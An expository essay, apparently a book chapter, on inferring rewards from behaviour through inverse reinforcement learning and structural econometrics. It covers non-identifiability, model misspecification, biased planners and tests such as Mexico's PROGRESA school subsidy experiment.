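Even a good deal of outside knowledge may not be enough to tell why an owner's decisions are not optimal. Suppose the log comes from the owner with the present bias, and the analyst learns from an invoice that a replacement costs 3. In truth, a worn machine costs 2 a period and the owner gives the future half its proper weight. But the log fits just as well if a worn machine costs 1.15 and the owner has no bias but believes that only a quarter of new machines wear out each period. The biased owner needs a service contract that forces timely replacement, while the misinformed owner needs better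 figures on wear.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that simplicity favours the wrong answers. These three explanations fit the log of any machine owner whose choices are consistent:

- The owner does what the log shows regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero.
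- The owner cares only about the present, and gets a reward of 1 for each action in the log and 0 for any other.
- The owner cares only about the present and always picks the worst action, and the rewards are the opposite of those in the second explanation.

A program can build any of the three explanations from the policy with a few extra instructions. It can also compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit it. So no explanation that fits the policy can be much shorter than these three.

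The same reasoning applies to a reward and its negative. Suppose that replacing a machine earns the owner 3 and running a worn one earns 2, and that the owner always chooses the plan that earns the least. The log would be identical to that of an owner who pays these amounts and tries to pay as little as possible. The programs for the two owners are about equally long, but a helper who mistook one owner for the other would do as much harm as possible. More generally, if nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

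Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is much longer than the three above. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. As evidence, they note that people disagree about what is rational, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

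How much the result matters depends partly on how long "a few extra instructions" are. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that their claim is false in some contrived languages. Suppose the reasonable explanation were the shortest, and turning it into one of the three took ten extra bits. If each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the analyst would favour the reasonable one by about a thousand to one. Many people would accept those odds, but no observation could improve them, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Moreover, reversing both the reward and the planner may require almost no extra bits.

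A more practical reply is that analysts can ask the owner how quickly the machines wear out, much as Rust asked Zurcher about replacement rates. Strictly speaking, the answer is only more behaviour, and analysts who believe it are assuming that the owner answers honestly. That assumption seems modest, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves favour adding assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. They call these assumptions normative because they express beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Machine-learning researchers have tried two that are easy to state. One is that people's planning is close to optimal with some noise, so a program can start with a near-optimal planner and adjust it to fit their behaviour.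 The other is that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks and can learn from those tasks how people plan.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied what happens when the analyst has unlimited data but the wrong model of behaviour. They first asked whether the inferred reward would have the same optimal policies as the true one.

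If the analyst assumes strict optimality, no error in the model is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Assuming Ramachandran and Amir's softmax rule, which uses ordinary action values, is much safer. It leads to the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. If an owner picks the better action 60 per cent of the time, however much is at stake, the analyst would misjudge the size of the costs but still identify the better action. The maximum causal entropy model lies in between. A decision maker who follows it may choose a worse action more often than a better one, for instance because the worse action leaves more options open.

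The present-biased owner fails even the weaker condition that the best action is chosen most often. Replacing a worn machine is the better action, but this owner keeps it 54 per cent of the time. Unlike random slips, a systematic bias can make a worse action the most frequent choice.

Skalse and Abate also asked when the inferred reward would rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. With either softmax model, a wrong noise scale is the only error sure to preserve the ranking, because it multiplies every reward by the same number. If the analyst has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward yields even the right optimal policies.

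Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (identical rankings of policies) to 1 (opposite rankings), after removing differences that don't affect the rankings. On this scale, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them.

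The fair loans that make rewards hard to identify also explain this result. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 but the analyst uses 0.91. The analyst then can't rule out a reward that adds 910 in advance for every worn machine and subtracts 1,000 one period later, because at 0.91 the later 1,000 is worth exactly 910 now. At the true discount factor, it is worth only 900. A program that maximised this reward would therefore gain 10 every time it ended up with a worn machine, and would never replace one.

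That is a worst case, and the restrictions that analysts use to identify a reward can exclude it. In the machine example, the analyst knows that a new machine costs nothing to run and that a replacement costs the same in both states, so the inferred reward cannot include a loan of 910. Using a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 gives costs of 3.01 and 1.99. Even an analyst who wrongly assumed that the optimal owner ignored the future would infer 2.16 and 2.84, a serious error but not an absurd one. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions might prevent some of the damage if the true reward satisfies them.

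Their 2024 paper has a similar result for small errors in the recorded behaviour. Suppose an owner replaces 50.1 per cent of worn machines in a factory's last period, when only the immediate costs matter. If the log shows 49.9 per cent, the analyst will wrongly infer that the owner prefers keeping worn machines to replacing them. Their measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it can treat this as a complete reversal, even though the owner is nearly indifferent and would lose little from the wrong choice. An analyst who cares about the size of the loss has less reason to worry about these errors than about the discount factor.

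### Are people's mistakes in their beliefs?

Rawat and Rust say chess programs that beat every human player prove that people are not perfect optimisers. It is harder to find out whether people plan badly or plan well but from false beliefs. Rawat and Rust say there has been little work on this question, and mention one study of tennis and one of laboratory subjects.

Sport is useful because the analyst can take the reward as known. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), Axel Anderson and colleagues, including Rust, assumed that a professional server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The state is the score, the action is the direction of the serve, and the transition probabilities are the server's chances of moving to each next score. With the reward fixed, the analyst infers what the server must believe about each direction, which reverses the usual problem of inferring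 the reward. Rawat and Rust report the study's conclusion that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

Small distortions can substantially reduce a player's success. If points are independent, a tennis server who wins 62 per cent of points wins about 78 per cent of games, while one who wins 60 per cent of points wins about 74 per cent. A mistaken belief that makes a server lose two more points in a hundred therefore makes the server lose about four more games in a hundred.

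The conclusion about beliefs depends on the researchers' restrictions on the form beliefs could take and on their assumption that servers plan well given what they believe. A server with correct beliefs and poor planning could choose the same directions. The reward is hard to dispute, which helps, although a player saving energy for the next set wants more than to win the current game.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set both the probabilities and the payoffs, and so knows what a subject ought to believe. Mu and colleagues (2025) found that their subjects chose suboptimally because their beliefs differed from those implied by Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine prior probabilities with new evidence.

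An older experiment shows more clearly what people do instead. In *Are People Bayesian?* (1995), El-Gamal and Grether studied subjects who saw a sample of coloured balls and had to say which of two bingo cages it came from. Some people choose the cage that looks more like the sample and ignore how likely each cage was to begin with, which psychologists call representativeness. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are red, the experimenter uses A one time in three, and four of the six balls drawn are red. The sample has the same proportion of red balls as A, but by Bayes' rule the probability that it came from A is only 41 per cent. An analyst who assumed that a subject answering A was a good Bayesian would have to conclude that the subject valued being right about A at least 1.42 times as much as being right about B.

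El-Gamal and Grether specified a list of possible rules, allowed for random errors and used the data to assign subjects to rules. Bayes' rule was the most common, followed by representativeness. Rust considers this a good model for structural estimation generally, and notes that the study would have been impossible if subjects could have used any rule at all. The results depend heavily on the list, because a subject who used a rule missing from it would have been assigned to the nearest listed rule.

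### Putting the bias into the model

In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman applied the same idea to planning. Their programs infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. For hyperbolic discounters, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that, so they tend to put things off.

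Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case of this. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it, the reward comes later, and the penalty for finishing late is very small. Suppose the reward is 3 and Alice gives everything after today half weight. Working today is worth $-1+1.5=0.5$ to her, and working tomorrow seems to be worth half of $3-1$, which is 1, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every morning until the ninth day, when she writes the paper because she can't postpone it any further.

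If Alice chose optimally, she would write the paper on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans compared a model of optimal choice with random noise to one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first model assigned a probability near one to the conclusion that finishing the paper mattered less to Alice than avoiding the work. When she finished, its estimate of the reward returned to roughly its starting value, because random noise now best explained all nine days. The second model never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

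The second model had an advantage because the researchers had specified the right type of bias for it. They had also given both models the cost of a day's work. In the machine example, the analyst similarly needs the price of a replacement, which an invoice can supply. If the analyst also knows that the owner is present-biased, knows the ordinary discount factor and is sure that the owner has correct beliefs about wear, the analyst can infer from the log both the cost of a worn machine, 2, and the weight on the future, 0.5.

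A known bias can even make a reward easier to infer. Suppose an owner has no preference shocks and a worn machine costs 2 a period, and the analyst knows only that a replacement costs between 0 and 5. A far-sighted owner replaces worn machines at any price in that range, so the analyst learns nothing about the price from the log. An owner who considers only the current period replaces them only if the price is below 2. An analyst who knows this can tell from a single decision about a worn machine which side of 2 the price is on. But an analyst who wrongly thinks this owner is far-sighted will conclude, on seeing a worn machine kept, that a replacement costs more than 5.27. Rawat and Rust cite a related 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

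### When the decision maker cannot see the state

Choi and Kim's method, which uses a partially observable MDP, is for decision makers who see the state imperfectly but reason about it correctly. Suppose that a worn machine sounds rough 80 per cent of the time and a new one 20 per cent. If the owner kept a new machine last period, it has an even chance of being worn now, and a rough sound raises that chance to 80 per cent. If the owner has just replaced the machine, a rough sound doesn't change the chance that it is worn. The owner may therefore respond differently to the same sound, and an analyst who looked only at the sound would think the owner was inconsistent.

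The analyst has to know how often each kind of machine sounds rough and what the owner believed at the start. For example, one owner in the table mistakes one machine in five. (This owner is simpler than Choi and Kim's and treats every guess as certain.) An analyst who knows this error rate can recover the choices the owner meant to make, and from them the true costs of 3 and 2. An analyst who thinks the rate is only one in ten will infer costs of 2.12 and 1.38.

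Cognitive scientists go further and allow for beliefs that are plainly false. Rawat and Rust describe a line of research, called Bayesian theory of mind, that treats people as planners in a partially observable MDP and infers their beliefs as well as their desires. On this approach, the person outside the closed café may have wanted coffee and been wrong about the opening hours. But without some evidence about what the person could have known, the analyst cannot rule out that the person simply likes walks.

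### Planning only a few steps ahead

Limited planning may do little harm. A machine owner who considers only this period and the next replaces 64 per cent of worn machines, compared with 66 per cent for one who plans for ever. An analyst who assumes unlimited foresight will infer costs of 3.06 and 1.94 from the first owner's decisions. Even an analyst who knew every cost would need about 1,400 decisions to tell the two owners apart by how they treat worn machines. If the costs are unknown, no number of decisions is enough. The short horizon has little effect here because most of the benefit of a new machine comes quickly. It would have a larger effect where the benefit comes late, as with students who look only two days ahead and so never study for an exam at the end of term.

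Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Andreas Hula and colleagues infer how many steps ahead people plan in simple economic games, and how impulsive they are. To do the same for the machine owner, the analyst would have to know what the owner assumes about everything beyond the horizon. The figures above are for an owner who treats it as worth nothing. Another owner with the same horizon and costs might value it by a rule of thumb, such as the machine's second-hand price, and would then choose differently.

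### People who want different things

If several people supplied the log, the analyst needs to know who made which decision. Steinhardt and Evans borrow a distinction from economics between panel data, which follow the same people over time, and repeated cross-sections, which observe different people each time. In their example, a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech. Polls of different people before and after the speech cannot show whether 2 per cent of voters changed sides or 6 per cent moved one way and 4 per cent the other. Internet companies mostly have the less useful kind of data, short records of many people.

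The two machine owners in the table are easy to separate with panel data. One replaces 86 per cent of worn machines and the other 38 per cent. In ten decisions each, the first would typically replace nine machines and the second four, and the analyst could then estimate a reward for each owner. In an anonymous log, the same decisions look like those of a single owner who replaces 62 per cent.

When there are many people with short records, the analyst usually assumes a small number of types and estimates each type's reward together with the chance that a given person belongs to it. The analyst needs some idea of how many types there are and must decide what they differ in. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2002), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, sorted laboratory subjects into types in a task that required planning ahead, to find out how people behave in such problems. Outside the laboratory,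 someone who rarely replaces a worn machine may face a high price, give too little weight to the future, or own an unusually sturdy machine. A longer record will show that the difference between owners lasts, but not which of these explains it.

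## Do inferred rewards predict behaviour in new conditions?

In the machine example, several rewards fit the same log perfectly but led to different predictions of what the owner would do if machines wore more slowly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right, even on decisions left out of the estimation. A harder test is to predict what people will do after their circumstances change and compare the prediction with what they did. Engineers often instead build a system that maximises the inferred reward and measure how well it works.

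### New trips on familiar streets

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) ran a test of the first kind with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They inferred the drivers' road preferences from some trips and used them to predict the routes taken on others. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths. The figure appears to be the average share of distance that predicted and actual routes had in common, so a model could score 80 per cent without predicting a single whole route correctly. A program that always predicted the fastest route would probably also score well, since many trips have one obvious main road.

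Testing on new trips can expose a model that has only memorised the old ones. But the new trips involved the same streets and drivers, so a program that copied the drivers' turns could also pass with enough data. The log of the choice probabilities, the stand-in reward that only reproduces old behaviour, could pass too.

Road networks are also a lenient test of an inferred reward, because a given turn always leads to the same street. Suppose the analyst wrongly infers that drivers gain 5 whenever they enter the city centre and lose 5 whenever they leave it. If drivers don't discount within a trip, the two amounts cancel on any trip that passes through. A trip that ends in the centre earns the extra 5 whichever route it takes. So if the council closes a bridge, the analyst will still predict the right detour, although the reward is wrong. Unlike the machine owner's loan, this error doesn't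 affect the predicted choices in any environment, because the amounts depend on the street the driver actually reaches.

In a 2023 study, Zhao and Liang applied adversarial IRL to taxi journeys in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust think the method succeeded because road networks have deterministic transitions and because Zhao and Liang wanted to match observed journeys, not predict counterfactual ones. Its success with taxis is therefore weak evidence that it would work for Zurcher's buses.

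### School subsidies in Mexico

The best-known test under new conditions comes from PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico began in 1997 to pay poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government ran the programme's second phase as an experiment, choosing 320 villages at random to receive the payments and keeping 186 others for comparison. Payments averaged 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of an average family's income, and more than three-quarters of the money was for schooling.

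Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated a structural model using data on families who had never received a school subsidy. The data came from comparison villages and from the subsidised villages before payments began. They then used the model to predict school attendance under the subsidy and compared the predictions with actual attendance in the villages that received it. A later version appeared as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006).

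How can anyone predict the effect of a subsidy from families who never had one? School was free, so its price had never varied. But a child at school can't earn a wage, and children's wages did vary. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that has one child and thinks only about the present. Let $w$ be the wage the child could earn, $b$ the subsidy for attending school, $\alpha$ the average value in pesos that parents place on attendance, and $\sigma$ the spread of that value across families. If the values are normally distributed, the chance that the child goes to school is

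$$P(\text{school}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha + b - w}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the difference between $b$ and $w$ matters, so a subsidy of 2,000 pesos has the same effect as a wage that is 2,000 pesos lower. Suppose 70 per cent of children who could earn 6,000 pesos a year go to school, but only 50 per cent of those who could earn 8,000. Then a subsidy of 2,000 should raise the second group's attendance to 70 per cent. In a case this simple, the analyst could read the answer straight off the data without estimating a reward.

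The full model is much larger. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child. They also decide whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, does paid work. Parents value both money and their children's schooling, and they consider the future when they choose. Each couple belongs to one of three unobserved types, which differ in preferences and earning power. Todd and Wolpin chose the exact form of the reward partly by how well it fitted the data, so a good fit alone is not enough reason to trust the model.

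For children aged 12 to 15, predicted attendance under the subsidy was within 1 percentage point of actual attendance, at about 75 per cent for girls and 77 per cent for boys. The gaps were larger for narrower age groups.

| Group | Children | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12–13 | 145 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Boys, 12–13 | 141 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Girls, 14–15 | 78 | 57.3% | 51.3% |
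| Boys, 14–15 | 121 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

The girls' figures are puzzling, since gaps of 1.2 and 6.0 points can't average to less than 1. Perhaps the samples differed slightly. With so few children, even a perfect model would miss by several points. The standard error of the actual rate is about 6 points for the older girls and 4 for the older boys, so none of these gaps is strong evidence against the model, and agreement to within 1 point is partly luck.

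Attendance rates are also easier to predict than the effect of the subsidy, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that attendance would increase by 10.1 points in the villages that later received the subsidy. The experiment found an increase of between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on whether one compares villages, years or both. The prediction was successful, although predictions from the comparison villages fell slightly below this range.

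The model did worse for boys. It predicted an effect about as large as for girls, but the experimental estimates for boys were smaller and mostly not distinguishable from zero. Copying the untreated families' behaviour would have meant predicting no change, which might have been as accurate for these boys as the structural model's prediction. Todd and Wolpin had restricted their sample to families who sold no crops. Among all families, the experiment found effects of similar size for boys and girls, so the small effect for boys in the restricted sample may be due to chance.

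The model's largest errors were for children who had finished sixth grade and were behind in school. These children were deciding whether to go on to junior secondary school, the decision the subsidy was mainly meant to influence. The model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 percentage points for the girls in this group and 8.4 for the boys, though the experiment's estimates of the subsidy's effect on them were also imprecise.

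### What the subsidy tested

The experiment is a good test of whether a structural model can predict the response to a new public policy, but a much weaker test of the reward. A subsidy adds a known number of pesos to the payoff of one action and doesn't alter the chances of passing a grade or finding work. Under these conditions, every reward that fits the old behaviour predicts the same response, as with the machine owner and the fixed tax on replacements. This is only approximately true for the Mexican families, because in Todd and Wolpin's estimates an extra peso is worth slightly less to a richer family. The parents' true reward could therefore divide the value of schooling between present and future quite differently from the estimated one, and the prediction would hardly change.

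The experiment did test how parents weigh pesos against everything else they care about. Todd and Wolpin inferred this from children's wages, but they had little wage data because only about 8 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay. The model had to estimate what the others could have earned. The model overstated the average pay of working boys by about 10 per cent and that of working girls by 28 per cent.

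The experiment also tested the assumption that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. A mother who receives the subsidy might spend it differently from money her son brings home. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago allowed for this difference in a rival model of the same programme. To estimate their model, they needed the data on subsidised families that Todd and Wolpin had set aside for their test.

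A further worry is that families in the comparison villages may have kept their children at school because they expected to join the programme later. If so, a model without such expectations should fit the data worse in 1998, after the programme had started elsewhere, than in 1997. Todd and Wolpin found that the model fitted both years about equally well.

### Contests with simpler forecasts

The Mexican study had no serious reduced-form alternative to the structural model, because past data contained no subsidies or school fees from which to extrapolate. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier studies that had one.

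In the first, Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan gave workers a strong incentive to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to eligible workers over 55 who retired. Using only data from before 1982, they forecast the response with a structural model and with a probit, a standard statistical model of the probability of retiring. The structural model did better. One plausible reason is that a probit fitted to ordinary years cannot represent the effect of a temporary offer. Such an offer gives people who meant to retire in a year or two a reason to retire now, much as a temporary tax credit gave Lucas's firms a reason to buy equipment while it lasted.

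The second comparison was closer to a tie. Michael Keane and Wolpin (1997) estimated a structural model of occupational choice from data on American men aged 16 to 26, then forecast the occupations of the same and neighbouring generations at ages 27 to 44. The model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts of jobs and wages. Because short-sighted models can fit past choices so well, this failure is useful evidence that the men looked ahead. But the test involved no change in public policy. Employment also changes strongly with age, and Todd and Wolpin doubt that such data can distinguish finely between models that build in the same trend.

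The car rental company's successful experiment with older cars supports Cho and Rust's solution of the decision problem. It is not evidence for an inferred reward, because they had assumed that the company wanted profit.

### Readers who can always quit

Economists have recently begun to use adversarial IRL for counterfactuals too. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. Readers can pay for the next episode, wait until it becomes free or give up on the story. The state includes the text of the chapters, which has too many possible values to list in a table, so the reward is a neural network. The model also sorts readers into groups with different preferences. Two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and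 nearly all the purchases.

Since reading and paying are actions with their own rewards, the original guarantee for adversarial IRL doesn't apply. The researchers replace it with an economist's normalisation. As Rawat and Rust explain, quitting has a reward of zero and leads to a state that is worth zero for ever. With a noise scale of 1, the softmax rule then gives the value of any point in the story directly from how often readers quit there:

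$$V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{quit}\mid s)$$

Suppose 5 per cent of readers quit on reaching chapter 10 and 2 per cent on reaching chapter 11, while everyone else reads on at once. Being at chapter 10 is then worth 3.00, and being at chapter 11 is worth 3.91. The action value of reading chapter 10 is the log of 95/5, or 2.94. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chapter's own reward is $2.94 - 0.9 \times 3.91$, or −0.58, so readers seem to read chapter 10 for the sake of what follows.

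The inferred rewards depend on the questionable assumption that quitting feels the same everywhere. Suppose chapter 10 ends on a cliffhanger, so that giving up at the start of chapter 11 frustrates the reader and has a reward of −1. Chapter 11 is then worth only 2.91, and the reward for chapter 10 changes from negative to 0.32, although the quitting rates are the same as before. A platform could rely on either version to predict the effect of cutting an episode's price by a known amount, but not to decide whether to delete chapter 11.

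The study's main results come from simulations, in which free access lets readers who are willing to pay get past weak episodes and buy later ones, and the platform earns more by charging for gripping episodes. Rawat and Rust write that the study, like the Mexican one, accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave in a field experiment. But the abstract by Lee, Sudhir and Wang reports only counterfactual analyses and mentions no experiment, so it seems safer to treat the pricing results as untested.

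A separate study, *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?* by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, may offer a good test. It used a natural experiment in which an American fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, except in some series with strong cliffhangers. If the two platforms are similar enough, researchers could estimate the structural model on records from before the change and check whether it predicts this pattern.

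The only direct check of the method's counterfactuals so far is a simulation in the documentation for econirl's *AIRL-Het*, a software version of the method. The simulation has two groups of readers, 61 states and known rewards. The program assigned 89.5 per cent of the reading histories to the right group. The documentation also compares three changes by their regret, the value that the predicted behaviour loses compared with the best behaviour under the true reward.

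| Change | Largest regret in either group |
|---|---|
| One action becomes unavailable | 0.007 |
| A reward shifts by a known amount | 0.015 |
| The transition probabilities change | 0.119 |

The error is about eight times as large for new transition probabilities as for a known shift in the reward. Predictions for new transition probabilities generally need a normalisation, and the simulation suggests that they remain the hardest even with a correct one.

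### Systems built on an inferred reward

The largest test of the engineers' kind is the Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues (2024), in which a reward with 360 million parameters improved the recommended routes. A reward this large probably includes adjustments for individual stretches of road, such as a bonus for a street that drivers like for reasons the map doesn't record. Those adjustments will improve next week's recommendations, but they don't help predict how many people would use a bridge that hasn't been built, because there are no trips across it from which to learn a bonus. An economist's short list of preferences about time, distance and tolls would give worse recommendations but could at least be used to estimate the bridge's traffic.

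Self-driving cars should be a harder test, since they have to cope with situations missing from the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues, who report that rewards inferred by IRL generalised across drivers and guided the driving policy well in scenarios that were not part of its training. This is evidence that an inferred reward can work in unfamiliar states, but weaker evidence that it can work when transition probabilities change. A new arrangement of cars at a junction is a new state, but if the other drivers respond as they did in training, the transition probabilities are the same. They would change if the car were moved to a country where drivers yield less.

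In another driving study, from 2023, Yiren Lu and colleagues combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning, using a reward they specified rather than one inferred from human driving. The combination had 38 per cent fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This supports giving a car some objective beyond copying people, such as not crashing, but doesn't show whether IRL would find the right one.

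A system that performs well may also behave unlike the people it learned from or competes with. Remonda and colleagues (2021) trained racing programs with a reward for fast laps. The programs matched human speed but used the controls in a fundamentally different way. A forecaster who used that reward to predict a human driver's steering would have been badly wrong. Conversely, Abbeel and Ng's program drove acceptably even though its reward put the wrong sign on collisions.

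Performance is strong evidence about an inferred reward when researchers know the true reward and change the agent's body or surroundings. The disabled-ant experiment met both conditions. Pure imitation failed, and the inferred rewards ranged from useful to worthless. But the ant's designers had written its true reward, which researchers cannot do for a taxi driver.

### Predictions that still need a test

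Unlike the Mexican study, the Danish car-tax study (Gillingham and colleagues, 2022) had no treatment group against which to check its prediction that most citizens would gain from the new taxes. Even with a correct reward, the prediction could be wrong, because cheaper new cars also lower the price of used ones. The model therefore has to predict the whole second-hand market, and an error there could turn the predicted gain into a loss for people who already own a car.

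Todd and Wolpin also used their model to predict the effects of policies that the experiment did not include. Some of these predictions deserve more trust than others. One proposal drops the payments for the early grades and raises those from sixth grade up by 43 per cent, at the same total cost. The model predicts that this would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter. The payments are the same kind as those in the experiment and not very different in size, so the successful forecast for girls gives this prediction some support.

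Predicting the effect of a 30,000-peso bonus for finishing ninth grade requires more extrapolation. According to the model, the bonus would raise the share of children who finish by about ten percentage points but add less to average schooling than the actual subsidy, at about one and a half times the cost. This prediction depends on how parents weigh money that is several years away, but the experiment compared only the first year's attendance. When Todd and Wolpin used the model to forecast attendance from the time of a couple's marriage, without any subsidy, the forecasts were 6 to 10 points too low for children aged 12 to 15. Forecasts one year ahead had been off by at most 5 points.

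All these calculations hold children's wages fixed. If a national programme takes many children out of work, employers may offer higher wages to those who remain, and some families will then choose work over school. An experiment in a few hundred villages can miss part of this effect, so a model that matched the experiment's results could still overstate the programme's effect nationwide.

To test the reward itself, researchers need data on what people did after the consequences of their actions changed. Online platforms often change in this way. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) models which lectures and quizzes Coursera students take and how long they pause between them. Coursera later switched from releasing material in sequence to releasing it all at once, and the study tests its predictions on data from after the switch. Students who waited a week had previously found new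 lectures, but after the switch waiting brought nothing new. If a model attributed the earlier waits to a liking for breaks rather than to anticipation of new material, it would predict too many breaks under the new schedule.

Records from more than one schedule would also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof by Rolland and colleagues that rewards learned in several environments can transfer to a new one without being fully identified, provided the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) add that linear independence is not enough when data are limited, and that the possible error depends on how much the environments differ. A platform that had tried weekly and monthly releases could estimate the reward from both and predict what its students would do if it released everything at once.
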